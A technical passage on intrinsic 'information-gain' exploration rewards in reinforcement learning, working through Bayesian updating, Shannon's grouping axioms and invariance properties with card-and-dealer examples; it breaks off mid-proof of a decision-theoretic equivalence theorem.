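# Consistency properties of information-gain rewards for exploring agents

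## Rewards for learning and the properties asked of them

An information-gain reward is a reward that a learning agent receives for what it finds out about its surroundings, separate from any reward for success at a task. It is a type of *intrinsic reward*, or exploration bonus, used in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. There are many formulas for such bonuses, and their results differ. Some give a larger total reward for an answer that arrives in parts than for the same answer all at once, and others reward an agent for watching static on a screen. Consistency properties are conditions on the formula that rule out such results.

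Intrinsic rewards exist because task rewards are often rare. A robot that earns one point at the exit of a maze, and nothing anywhere else, has no guidance until it reaches the exit by chance. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, still counts sparse and delayed rewards among the central obstacles to efficient learning. Making the agent take occasional random actions is enough in some environments. But Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that agents relying on this method tend to get stuck in poor behaviour where rewards are sparse and outcomes noisy. Designers therefore add an intrinsic bonus $r^i_t$ to the task reward $r^e_t$, so that the agent's reward at step $t$ becomes $r^e_t + \eta\, r^i_t$, where $\eta$ sets the weight of the bonus.

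Four kinds of bonus are common. Count-based bonuses are larger for situations the agent has rarely encountered, for instance $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ visits. Prediction-error bonuses reward the gap between what the agent's model predicted and what happened. Information-gain bonuses reward a change in the agent's beliefs about how the environment works. Learning-progress bonuses reward improvement in the agent's predictions, so an error that never shrinks earns no bonus.

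### Worlds, beliefs and returns

Suppose an ace lies face down in a row of eight cards, and the agent can turn cards over or put questions to a truthful dealer. A *world* is one possible way the environment responds to actions. Here there are eight worlds, one for each position of the ace, and the agent does not know which is actual. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next action from past actions and observations. The agent's *prior* gives its probabilities over worlds at the start, 1/8 each, and its *posterior* gives them after the observations so far. Bayes' rule takes the agent from an old belief $q$ to a new one after observation $o$:

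$$p(w \mid o) = \frac{q(w)\,P(o \mid w)}{P(o)}, \qquad P(o) = \sum_w q(w)\,P(o \mid w).$$

$P(o \mid w)$ is the probability of observation $o$ in world $w$, and $P(o)$ is the probability the agent assigns to $o$ before observing it. If the dealer reveals that the ace is among the left four cards, the posterior probability is 1/4 for each of those cards and zero for the rest.

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a belief is: $H(q) = -\sum_w q(w)\log_2 q(w)$, in bits. Eight equally likely positions give 3 bits, four give 2, and certainty gives 0. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how far a new belief $p$ has moved from an old belief $q$:

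$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w)\log_2\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

This divergence is the *information gain*. For the dealer's left-or-right answer, it is $\log_2\frac{1/4}{1/8}$, or 1 bit. *Mutual information* is the information gain expected before the answer arrives, $I(W;O) = H(W) - H(W \mid O)$, where $H(W \mid O)$ averages the remaining entropy over the possible observations. Mutual information is never negative, but it is an average of $\log_2\frac{p(w \mid o)}{q(w)}$ over pairs of world and observation, and this quantity can be negative for a single pair, as Belikov (2026) notes in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*. This happens when an honest clue makes the true card seem less likely.

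The *return* is the total the agent tries to maximise in expectation, $G = \sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t$. The *discount* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. Three questions that each halve the row give one bit apiece, for a return of 3 with no discount ($\gamma = 1$) and $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$ with $\gamma = 0.9$. If a dealer shows the agent the ace on the first step, the return is 3 in both cases. Discounting thus adds a preference for speed that is unrelated to how information is measured, and the properties below that compare sums of rewards concern undiscounted sums. One reason to discount is that the undiscounted total can be infinite over an endless life. *Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) gives the example of a coin of unknown bias, where the expected gain from $T$ tosses grows like $\log T$.

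### Two facts about Bayesian updating

Before it looks, a Bayesian agent cannot expect its belief to move in any particular direction. Averaged over what it might see, the posterior equals the prior:

$$\sum_o P(o)\,p(w \mid o) = \sum_o q(w)\,P(o \mid w) = q(w).$$

Suppose the agent turns over the leftmost card. With probability 1/8 it finds the ace, and its belief that the ace is there rises to 1. Otherwise that belief falls to 0, so on average it stays at 1/8. The belief for each other position falls to 0 if the agent finds the ace and rises to 1/7 if it doesn't, which also averages to 1/8.

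It follows that expected information gain equals the expected fall in entropy. Write $p_o$ for the posterior after $o$ and split the logarithm in the divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}\,D(p_o \,\|\, q) = \sum_o P(o)\sum_w p(w \mid o)\log_2 p(w \mid o) \;-\; \sum_w \Big(\sum_o P(o)\,p(w \mid o)\Big)\log_2 q(w).$$

The bracketed term is the expected posterior, which equals $q(w)$, so the expression reduces to $H(q) - \mathbb{E}\,H(p_o)$, the mutual information between world and observation. For the leftmost card, the gain is 3 bits with probability 1/8 and $\log_2(8/7)$, about 0.19 bits, with probability 7/8, which averages 0.54 bits. Entropy starts at 3 bits and ends at either 0 or $\log_2 7$, about 2.81 bits, with an average of 2.46, so the expected fall in entropy is also 0.54 bits.

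Both facts require exact Bayesian updating and averages weighted by the agent's forecast $P(o)$, not by the true frequencies. Neither is guaranteed for a trained network that only approximates its posterior.

### The properties

Write $d(p,q)$ for the reward an agent gets when its belief moves from $q$ to $p$. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) compare information gain with three other choices of $d$: the Brier reward $\sum_w (p(w)-q(w))^2$, the Hellinger reward $\sum_w (\sqrt{p(w)}-\sqrt{q(w)})^2$ and the Absolute reward $\sum_w |p(w)-q(w)|$. The Hellinger and Absolute rewards are examples of a *belief-movement reward*, which equals some distance between the old and new posteriors. Several pictures below use the Absolute reward because it is easy to compute by hand and its failures are instructive. It is 1 each time an answer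 halves the row of cards, and 1.75 if the dealer shows the ace straight away.

*Sequential invariance* requires the same expected total whether given evidence arrives at once or in steps. With $q_A$ for the belief after evidence $A$ and $q_{AB}$ for the belief after $A$ and $B$ together,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[d(q_A,q) + d(q_{AB},q_A)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[d(q_{AB},q)\big].$$

An agent with the Absolute reward earns a total of 3 if it finds the ace by halving the possibilities three times, but only 1.75 if it learns the answer all at once.

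*Order invariance* asks for less. Both pieces of evidence arrive separately, and only their order changes:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[d(q_A,q) + d(q_{AB},q_A)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[d(q_B,q) + d(q_{AB},q_B)\big].$$

Under the Absolute reward, a left-or-right hint followed by the full answer earns 2.5, while the full answer followed by the now useless hint earns 1.75, so the agent leaves the answer until last. In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) show that sequential invariance, which they call "combination-invariance", is equivalent to order invariance plus the rule that an unchanged belief earns nothing.

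How finely someone has drawn up the list of possibilities should not matter either. *Partition invariance* means that the reward stays the same when one splits, merges or relabels outcomes, states or questions without changing what the agent learns. For worlds, suppose each $w$ splits into copies $(w,i)$ in fixed proportions $\lambda_i$, and no observation can tell the copies apart. Then

$$d(p\times\lambda,\; q\times\lambda) = d(p,q), \qquad (p\times\lambda)(w,i) = p(w)\,\lambda_i.$$

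The name comes from a standard picture in probability theory. *On the Structure of Information* (2024) describes an observation as dividing the possibilities into blocks and revealing which block holds the truth, so a finer division gives more information. Economists use a related property, "Invariance under Compression", which Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019) identify as the key axiom of the Shannon model of rational inattention, a theory of choice under limited attention. When a reward lacks the property, an agent can increase its reward by *question splitting*, dividing one inquiry into several without learning more. If it receives information gain separately for each of the eight questions "is the ace here?", a single look at the ace earns 4.35 bits instead of 3.

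*Evidence monotonicity* compares whole policies:

$$\pi \succ \rho \;\Longrightarrow\; J(\pi) > J(\rho).$$

$J$ is the expected return, and $\pi \succ \rho$ means that $\pi$ gathers strictly better evidence. Viteri and colleagues define "better" through imitation. A fixed, possibly random procedure that does not know the actual world must be able to use the history $\pi$ collects to produce histories distributed like those of $\rho$, to any desired accuracy and in every world. The reverse must be impossible. A weak version of the property requires only that evidence at least as good never earn less. An agent on the Absolute reward that can either see the ace or ask two halving questions will ask the questions, because they earn 2 and seeing the ace earns 1.75, and it will never learn which of the last two cards is the ace.

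*Noise indifference* requires that random observations which reveal nothing about the world earn nothing:

$$P(o \mid w) = P(o)\ \text{for every } w \text{ and } o \;\Longrightarrow\; r = 0.$$

An uninformative observation does not change the posterior, so it earns nothing under any reward of the form $d(p,q)$ with $d(q,q)=0$. It may still earn something under a reward that depends on the raw observation. For example, an agent rewarded for prediction error can keep watching a television that changes channels at random, because it can never predict the next picture. This is the *noisy-TV problem*, familiar from experiments with game-playing agents.

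A last condition concerns how payments accumulate. Let $\phi$ be a *potential*, a number attached to the agent's state or belief, and pay the agent for changes in it, $r_t = \gamma\phi_{t+1} - \phi_t$. Everything in between then cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t = \gamma^T\phi_T - \phi_0.$$

The potential can measure how close the agent is to a goal. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, propose letting it depend on everything the agent has seen so far, so that it can reflect knowledge as well as position. If an agent earns reward for each step towards a goal but loses none for each step away, the rewards don't cancel, and it can keep earning more by walking in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs in hand-made rewards to formulas that lack this potential-based form.

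### On every path, or only on average

Some of these conditions, when they hold, hold on every run. A potential cancels algebraically, regardless of what the agent sees. Partition invariance for worlds, as stated above, constrains each pair of beliefs separately. A reward with $d(q,q)=0$ is zero whenever an observation is uninformative, and information gain is never negative, whatever the evidence.

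Sequential invariance and order invariance equate expected values, and information gain likewise matches the fall in entropy only in expectation. Evidence monotonicity compares expected returns, so it does not guarantee anything about a single run. In one run, information gain and the fall in entropy can differ widely. Suppose an agent looking for the ace among eight cards assigns probability 0.93 to the leftmost card and 0.01 to each of the others. If it turns over the leftmost card and finds no ace, its entropy rises from 0.56 to 2.81 bits, yet the information gain is 3.84 bits because its belief has changed a lot. If the ace is there, which is more likely, entropy falls by 0.56 bits and the information gain is only 0.10 bits. Weighted by the probabilities of the two outcomes, the information gain and the fall in entropy both average 0.37 bits.

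The literature uses the name "information gain" for two different quantities. Caron and colleagues define it as the fall in entropy, while Sun and colleagues define it as the divergence. Without discounting, a reward equal to the fall in entropy is a potential-based reward on beliefs, so it adds up exactly on every path, but it is sometimes negative. The divergence is never negative but adds up only on average. Frankel and Kamenica observe that any measure of information that is non-negative, zero for an unchanged belief and order-invariant on every path must be zero everywhere.

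Sun and colleagues illustrate the same point with a simulation. They drew 1,000 samples from a distribution over three outcomes, with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and gave them to a Bayesian learner whose prior was centred on equal probabilities. The sum of the one-step gains rose throughout. The divergence between the current posterior and the original prior went up and down, because some samples moved the posterior back towards the prior, and the two curves ended far apart. The sum of information gains therefore has a clear meaning when an agent is planning ahead, but a much less clear one when it is adding up the gains it has already received.

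### Four views of what the reward must satisfy

In *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, Ginebra (2007) found no universal agreement among statisticians on what may count as a valid measure of the information in an experiment. For exploring agents, there are four views on this question.

One view, which goes back to Claude Shannon's axioms for entropy, is that an inquiry must be worth the same total amount of information however one divides it into parts. Frankel and Kamenica start from decisions instead, and accept a measure of information only if it equals the value of the news to someone facing some decision problem. Viteri and colleagues require that a policy that gathers strictly better evidence always earn strictly more reward. In the tradition that began with Ng and colleagues, a bonus is only an aid to learning a task, and it must never change which policy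 is best at that task.

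## The view that information must add up

On this view, dividing an inquiry into parts does not change its worth. Finding the ace among eight cards removes 3 bits of uncertainty whether the agent asks one question or three. The case for this view rests on a uniqueness theorem, which shows that entropy is the only measure of uncertainty that satisfies a few mild conditions and a rule for adding up the parts of a choice. Because information gain is the expected fall in entropy, the theorem supports it too.

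### Shannon's axioms

In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, looked for a measure $H(p_1,\dots,p_n)$ of how uncertain someone is about which of $n$ events will happen. He set three conditions:

- *Continuity*: a small change in the probabilities changes $H$ only slightly.
- *Monotonicity*: if all $n$ events are equally likely, $H$ increases with $n$.
- *Grouping*: if a choice breaks down into two successive choices, the original $H$ is the weighted sum of the values of $H$ for the parts.

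Shannon illustrated grouping with three events of probability 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Instead of choosing among all three at once, one can toss a fair coin to decide between the likeliest event and the other two, and then, if necessary, choose between those two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The three events keep their probabilities, so grouping requires

$$H\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\tfrac16\right) = H\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12\,H\left(\tfrac23,\tfrac13\right).$$

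The weight is 1/2 because the second choice arises only half the time. Entropy satisfies the equation, since the left side is 1.459 bits and the right side is $1 + \tfrac12 \times 0.918$, also 1.459. Separating off the least likely event first gives the same total, $H(\tfrac56,\tfrac16) + \tfrac56 H(\tfrac35,\tfrac25) = 0.650 + 0.809 = 1.459$.

Shannon proved that only functions of the form $-K\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ meet all three conditions, where the positive constant $K$ amounts to a choice of unit. The proof begins with equally likely events. Let $A(n)$ be the uncertainty of a choice among $n$ of them. A choice among $s^m$ events is the same as $m$ successive choices among $s$, so grouping gives $A(s^m) = m\,A(s)$. To compare $s$ with another number $t$, take a large $n$ and find the $m$ for which $s^m \le t^n < s^{m+1}$. Monotonicity then gives

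$$\frac{m}{n} \le \frac{A(t)}{A(s)} \le \frac{m+1}{n},$$

and taking logarithms of $s^m \le t^n < s^{m+1}$ places $\log t/\log s$ between the same two bounds. For $s=2$ and $t=3$, for example, $3^{12}$ lies between $2^{19}$ and $2^{20}$, so both ratios lie between 1.58 and 1.67. As $n$ grows the bounds close in, the two ratios must be equal, and $A(n) = K\log n$.

Unequal probabilities follow from grouping. Imagine six equally likely tickets, three marked *a*, two marked *b* and one marked *c*. Drawing a ticket is the same as choosing a letter with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 and then choosing among the tickets with that letter. In bits,

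$$\log_2 6 = H\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\tfrac16\right) + \tfrac12\log_2 3 + \tfrac13\log_2 2 + \tfrac16\log_2 1,$$

so $H = 2.585 - 1.126 = 1.459$. The same argument works for any fractions, and continuity covers the remaining cases.

Later mathematicians managed with less. In *On Measures of Entropy and Information*, Rényi gives what he considers the simplest set of postulates, due to D. K. Faddeev. Faddeev dropped monotonicity and kept continuity, indifference to the order of the events, and a unit of measurement. He needed grouping only for the case where one event splits into two:

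$$H(tp_1,(1-t)p_1,p_2,\dots,p_n) = H(p_1,\dots,p_n) + p_1\,H(t,1-t).$$

### Adding up what a process loses

Weighted sums of logarithms may still look like something built into the grouping axiom. In *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss*, Baez, Fritz and Leinster (2011) reach the same formula from conditions that look simpler. They consider processes that discard detail, such as reporting only which half of the row contains the ace, and give each process $f$ a non-negative number $F(f)$, its information loss. They assume that:

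- the loss from two processes in succession is the sum of their separate losses;
- if a coin with probability $\lambda$ decides which of two processes to run, the loss is $\lambda$ times one loss plus $1-\lambda$ times the other;
- a slight change in a process changes its loss only slightly.

It follows that $F(f) = c\,(H(p) - H(q))$, where $p$ gives the probabilities before the process, $q$ gives those after it, and $c$ is a constant. Reducing the exact position of the ace to "left" or "right" loses 2 bits, and forgetting the half as well loses 1 more, for a total of 3. For an exploring agent, the loss is the uncertainty that a coarse answer leaves. The loss depends on the probabilities, not just on how many outcomes merge. Merging two outcomes loses one bit if each had probability 1/2, but nothing if one of them was certain.

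The proof reduces the problem to Faddeev's theorem. Let $I(p)$ be the loss from discarding all information about an outcome with probabilities $p$. Running $f$ and then discarding what remains also discards everything, so $F(f) = I(p) - I(q)$. Suppose $f$ discards which ticket someone drew but keeps its letter. By the coin rule, its loss is the average of $I$ over the letters, and setting this equal to $I(p)-I(q)$ gives the grouping axiom. Leinster's book *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) describes the two additive conditions as rules for processes in series and in parallel.

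### Lindley's chain rule

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley applied Shannon's measure to experiments. As *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* explains, Lindley proposed that when the goal is simply to learn, the natural measure of success is the negative entropy of the final posterior. The best experiment maximises its expected value, which is the same as maximising the mutual information between world and data. For two pieces of evidence $X$ and $Y$, Lindley's measure obeys the chain rule

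$$I(W;X,Y) = I(W;X) + I(W;Y \mid X).$$

To prove it, add and subtract the entropy that remains after $X$:

$$H(W) - H(W \mid X,Y) = \big[H(W) - H(W \mid X)\big] + \big[H(W \mid X) - H(W \mid X,Y)\big].$$

Sequential invariance follows at once, because each term is an expected divergence. With $q_X$ for the belief after $X$ and $q_{XY}$ for the belief after both, the chain rule becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\,D(q_{XY}\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}\,D(q_X\,\|\,q) + \mathbb{E}\,D(q_{XY}\,\|\,q_X).$$

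The left side does not depend on which piece of evidence came first, so order invariance holds too.

Suppose the agent will turn over the leftmost of the eight cards and also ask the dealer whether the ace is in the left half. Turning the card first earns an expected 0.54 bits, and the question then adds 0.86. Asking first earns 1 bit, and the card then adds 0.41. Both orders total 1.41 bits.

The condition "given $X$" is essential. The card alone gives 0.54 bits and the question alone gives 1 bit, but the sum of 1.54 bits overstates their combined gain because some of their information overlaps. *Simulation-based optimal Bayesian experimental design for nonlinear systems* (2011) includes a general proof that the expected gain from two experiments need not equal the sum of their separate gains, even if their random errors are independent. The gains do add up if each experiment's gain counts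 only the new information it provides, given the results so far.

The chain rule is now a standard tool for planning sequences of experiments. *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (2021) proves that any deterministic policy has the same expected total reward whether information gain is rewarded all at once at the end or after each experiment. *Policy-Based Bayesian Experimental Design for Non-Differentiable Implicit Models* (2022) extends the analysis to policies that choose experiments partly at random. Because the two totals are equal, a designer can give an agent that learns by trial and error feedback after every observation without changing which policy is best. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) uses the cumulative sum of the gains to train a neural network that chooses experiments, so that each choice reflects its effect on later experiments.

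*Adjoint-Compatible Surrogates of the Expected Information Gain for Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) studies when to switch on sensors in a changing physical system. The chain rule divides the total expected information gain exactly among the measurement times, but the terms are hard to compute because evaluating them would mean simulating whole sequences of observations and repeatedly updating the posterior. The method therefore replaces the true posterior with approximations.

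### Planning with information gain

Sun and colleagues prove a version of the chain rule that suits an agent in the middle of its exploration. Let $q$ be an earlier belief, $p$ the current one, and $r$ the belief after some future observations. The proof splits one logarithm:

$$\log\frac{r(w)}{q(w)} = \log\frac{r(w)}{p(w)} + \log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

Multiply by $r(w)$, sum over worlds, and average over the future observations. The first term on the right becomes the expected gain still to come. In the second, only $r(w)$ varies, and its average is the current belief $p(w)$, so the term becomes $D(p\,\|\,q)$. Hence

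$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(r\,\|\,q)\big] = D(p\,\|\,q) + \mathbb{E}\big[D(r\,\|\,p)\big].$$

Here $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is information the agent has already gained and can no longer change. If $q$ is the agent's original prior, maximising the gain still to come therefore also maximises the expected gain over its whole life. Sun and colleagues warn that this split comes from the form of the Kullback-Leibler divergence and need not hold for other measures.

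They use it to define a *curiosity value*. Let $h$ be the history so far, $\bar g(a \mid h)$ the expected information gain from action $a$, and $\tau$ the number of actions left. With $V_0 = 0$,

$$Q_\tau(h,a) = \bar g(a \mid h) + \mathbb{E}_o\,V_{\tau-1}(hao), \qquad V_\tau(h) = \max_a Q_\tau(h,a),$$

where $hao$ is the history extended by the action and its observation. Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of recursion for ordinary rewards. Sun and colleagues prove by induction that an agent that always picks the action with the highest $Q_\tau$ has the greatest possible expected gain for any finite number of steps, though an endless life can make the value infinite.

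Under the recursion, the best action can be one that gives the agent no immediate information. Suppose the agent can turn over a card, or spend one step walking to the dealer, who will then show it the ace. With one step left, it should turn over a card, which gains 0.54 bits. With two steps left, turning over two cards gains 1.06 bits, while walking to the dealer gains 0 bits on the first step and 3 on the second, so an agent that looks only one step ahead makes the wrong choice. The computation grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead. With 4 actions and 10 possible observations, each extra step multiplies the work by 40.

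### What happens on a single run

These equations concern expected values. Suppose an agent has a belief of 0.9 in one of two worlds. A contrary report brings it down to 0.5, and a favourable one takes it back to 0.9. The two information gains are

$$0.5\log_2\tfrac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\log_2\tfrac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.74, \qquad 0.9\log_2\tfrac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\log_2\tfrac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53.$$

The agent receives 1.27 bits of reward although nothing has changed on balance. A reward equal to the realised fall in entropy avoids this. Entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 and falls back to 0.47, so the agent receives −0.53 and then +0.53, which cancel. The drawback is that the agent receives a negative reward for an honest and relevant report.

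A Bayesian agent cannot plan to profit from such round trips, because other runs compensate for them. Suppose its belief starts at 0.5 and two independent witnesses, each right 90% of the time, report which of two worlds is actual. With probability 0.82 they agree, and the belief in the world they name rises to 0.9 and then to 0.988. With probability 0.18 they disagree, and the belief returns to 0.5. The table shows three ways to reward the two reports, in bits.

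| Payment rule | Witnesses agree | Witnesses disagree | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence, as each report arrives | 0.531 + 0.096 = 0.627 | 0.531 + 0.737 = 1.268 | 0.742 |
| Realised fall in entropy | 0.531 + 0.374 = 0.905 | 0.531 − 0.531 = 0 | 0.742 |
| Each step scored from the final belief | 0.809 + 0.096 = 0.905 | −0.737 + 0.737 = 0 | 0.742 |

If the agent heard both witnesses at once, the divergence would be 0.905 when they agree and 0 when they disagree, which also averages 0.742. Rewarding the agent for the divergence after each report gives too little when the witnesses agree and too much when they disagree, but these errors cancel on average.

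The bottom row follows a proposal by Duersch and Catanach (2020) in *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief* to measure every past step using the agent's latest belief $r$. A move from $q_0$ to $q_1$ is then worth $\sum_w r(w)\log_2\frac{q_1(w)}{q_0(w)}$. With $r$ fixed, the values of successive steps add exactly on every run. But the value of a step changes as evidence comes in. The first witness is worth 0.531 bits at the time, 0.809 if the second agrees, and −0.737 if the second disagrees. An agent rewarded this way would need its earlier rewards revised after every observation.

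Duersch and Catanach also reject the fall in entropy as a measure of information gained, because it captures only a difference in uncertainty. They illustrate the problem with a program that recognises handwritten digits. Correcting a wrong label from 3 to 0 doesn't change the entropy-based score for the program's prediction, although it changes how good the prediction was.

In the three-outcome simulation by Sun and colleagues, the gap between the two totals is much larger than in the witness example. Their learner's prior was as strong as if it had already seen 50 draws, split equally among the outcomes. If the 1,000 draws came in exactly the true proportions, the one-step gains would sum to about 4 bits, yet the final posterior would be more than 15 bits from the prior, because the prior made such unequal proportions very improbable. The two totals agree when averaged over all the proportions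 the prior allows, weighted by their prior probability. Additivity therefore holds in expectation under the agent's own forecasts, but it isn't guaranteed in an environment the agent considered very improbable.

### Rényi and Tsallis entropies

Two well-known families of alternatives show what the grouping axiom excludes. For a positive number $\alpha$ other than 1, called the order, they are

$$R_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log_2\sum_i p_i^\alpha, \qquad T_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\Big(1-\sum_i p_i^\alpha\Big),$$

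the Rényi and Tsallis entropies. Both approach Shannon's entropy as $\alpha$ approaches 1, apart from the unit. The table compares the order-2 versions on Shannon's example and on two independent fair coins.

| Measure | (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) at once | The same in two stages | Two coins, summed separately | Two coins, measured jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 1.459 | 1.459 | 2 | 2 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 1.363 | 1.424 | 2 | 2 |
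| Tsallis, order 2 | 0.611 | 0.722 | 1 | 0.75 |

Rényi entropy adds up over independent events but breaks the grouping axiom. Rényi introduced it to show that additivity for independent experiments is a much weaker requirement than grouping. Shannon's entropy is the ordinary average of $\log_2(1/p_i)$, and Rényi's is an exponential average of the same quantity.

Measures that compare two distributions can also add up over unrelated experiments without adding up over successive clues about the same question. *All you need is log* (Balsubramani, 2026) discusses measures that add over independent repetitions and never increase when someone processes the data. These two requirements force a logarithm, but they allow the whole family of Rényi divergences, which includes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and positive combinations of them. Most of the family would fail as rewards for an agent that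 learns in steps. For example, the order-2 Rényi divergence, $\log_2\sum_w p(w)^2/q(w)$, gives an expected reward of 1.08 for hearing the two witnesses one after the other but only 0.79 for hearing them together.

Tsallis entropy breaks both rules in the table, but it satisfies a modified grouping axiom in which the weight is $p^\alpha$ instead of $p$. For Shannon's example, this gives $0.5 + (\tfrac12)^2 \times 0.444 = 0.611$, the correct value. Baez and colleagues show that the information-loss theorem carries over to Tsallis entropy with one change. Losses still add over successive processes, but if a coin decides between two processes, their losses are weighted by $\lambda^\alpha$ and $(1-\lambda)^\alpha$. These weights do not add up to 1, so the weighted sum is not an ordinary expected value. At order 2, for example, if a fair coin decides between two processes that each lose one unit,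 the loss is only half a unit.

An agent can nevertheless be rewarded for the reduction in order-2 Tsallis entropy, averaged in the ordinary way. This reward has the same expected value as the Brier reward that Viteri and colleagues study. It is also sequentially invariant, because the chain rule holds for any loss function, as *On the Structure of Information* shows. Sequential invariance alone therefore does not require a logarithmic reward.

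Such a reward lacks partition invariance. With Shannon's three events, learning whether the most likely one happened lowers the order-2 Tsallis entropy by an expected 0.389. If the designer had listed the other two events as one, the same answer would lower it by 0.5. To rule this out, the designer can require that the value of an answer depend only on the probabilities of the possible answers. Sequential invariance then makes the total uncertainty equal to the value of the answer plus the expected remaining uncertainty, which is the grouping axiom. If the uncertainty measure is also continuous and doesn't depend on how the events are labeled, then by Faddeev's theorem it must be Shannon's entropy.

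### Is grouping only a convenience for coding?

Critics can object that Shannon was studying communication, where entropy determines how short an encoded message can be on average. The lengths of successive parts of a message add, so a measure of information should add as well. An explorer is not sending messages, so it is not obvious why its rewards should follow the same rule. Shannon himself wrote that his theory did not need the uniqueness theorem, and that the real justification for his definitions lay in their implications.

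Some accounts of information start from comparisons between experiments rather than from additivity. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) treats one requirement as the most fundamental, that a more informative experiment never receive a lower value. Ginebra's minimal requirements for a measure of information also start from such comparisons. According to *Optimal experimental design* (2024), Lindley's original argument had no basis in decision theory.

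Aczél (1984), in *Measuring information beyond communication theory*, agrees that the coding model has limited use elsewhere, but doesn't think grouping depends on it. The axiom describes what happens to uncertainty when one possible result of an experiment splits in two, which makes sense without any code. Aczél also reports a way to derive the logarithm from honest forecasting. Suppose a forecaster states probabilities for three or more events and receives a payment that depends only on $q$, the probability given to the event that happens. For honest forecasts always to maximise the expected payment, the payment must have the form $a\log q + b$, with $a$ positive. In 1979 José Bernardo used the same idea, with a scientist reporting beliefs in place of the forecaster, to give Lindley's criterion a foundation in decision theory.

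Other derivations start from logic. *Foundations of Inference* (Knuth and Skilling, 2012) uses symmetries in how statements combine, such as the fact that the grouping of terms in "A or B or C" doesn't matter. From these it derives the rules of probability, the Kullback-Leibler divergence and entropy without mentioning messages or codes.

These arguments show that the logarithm is more than an artefact of coding, but each relies on a further assumption. The forecasting argument assumes that the payment depends only on the probability given to the event that happened. Without that restriction, the Brier score, which penalises squared errors in the stated probabilities, also rewards honesty. Knuth and Skilling rely on a rule for combining independent systems. John Shore and Rodney Johnson used a similar rule, which is disputed, when they claimed that only Shannon's entropy satisfies their axioms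 for drawing inferences from incomplete information. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2023) objects that their axioms treat systems as independent when nothing is known about whether they are. On that account, Shannon's entropy is the right choice only if the systems really are independent.

Coherent beliefs do not require grouping either. An agent can update perfectly by Bayes' rule and still receive a Brier reward, because the reward affects what it tries to learn, not what it concludes. The case for grouping is strongest when a designer does not know what the knowledge will be used for and has no reason to favour one list of possibilities over another. If the use is known, some distinctions may not matter. Telling two diseases apart does not help a doctor who would treat both the same way, but information gain still rewards the test that separates them.

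## The view that information is whatever helps some decision

Frankel and Kamenica define information by its use in decisions, such as the doctor's choice of treatment. They call a measure $d(p,q)$ of the news that moves a belief from $q$ to $p$ *valid* if it equals the value of that news in some decision problem. This definition requires rewards to add up over steps, although it does not mention steps or sums. It does not require a logarithm.

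### What a piece of news is worth

A decision problem consists of a set of actions and a payoff $u(a,w)$ for each action $a$ in each world $w$. Let $a^*(q)$ be the best action for someone with belief $q$. News that moves the belief to $p$ is then worth

$$v(p,q) = \mathbb{E}_p\big[u(a^*(p),w)\big] - \mathbb{E}_p\big[u(a^*(q),w)\big].$$

Both averages use the new belief $p$, so $v$ is the amount by which the new action beats the old one, given what the person now knows. If payoffs are in money, it is the highest price the person could have paid for the news without regretting the purchase. The *cost of uncertainty* is how much worse someone expects to do than a person who knows the actual world:

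$$C(q) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\max_a u(a,w)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_q\big[u(a,w)\big].$$

Suppose the agent facing the eight cards gets one guess at the ace and wins a point if it is right. It guesses at random among the cards still possible, so at the start it wins with probability 1/8 and its cost of uncertainty is 7/8. If the dealer names the half containing the ace, the agent's chance rises to 1/4, so the news is worth 1/8. The next halving is worth 1/4 and the last 1/2, which brings the total to 7/8, the same as seeing the ace straight away. Information gain would give one bit for each answer, whereas the guesser gets most of the value from the last one.

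The simplest case has two worlds and two actions, where the second action is better once the probability of one world exceeds a cut-off $r$. News that moves this probability to $p$ is worth $|p-r|$ if the move crosses $r$, and nothing otherwise. With $r = 0.5$, a move from 0.49 to 0.9 is worth 0.4 and a move from 0.51 to 0.9 is worth nothing, although the two moves are almost the same.

### The equivalence theorem and its proof

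Frankel and Kamenica's first theorem states that a measure is valid if and only if it is zero when the belief does not change, is never negative, and is order-invariant. The first and third conditions together are equivalent to sequential invariance, so the valid measures are the non-negative ones that add up, in expectation, over steps.

One direction of the proof starts from a decision problem. The first two properties follow from the definition, because $a^*(p)$ is by definition the best action under $p$. For order invariance, let $V(q) = \max_a \mathbb{E}_q[u(a,w)]$ and average $v$ over the possible results of an observation $A$. The first term of $v$ becomes $\mathbb{E}\,V(q_A)$. In the second term the action stays fixed at $a^*(q)$, so its expected payoff is linear in the belief. Posteriors average to the prior, so this term becomes $V(q)$. The first term of $C$ is linear too and drops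 out of any expected change, which leaves

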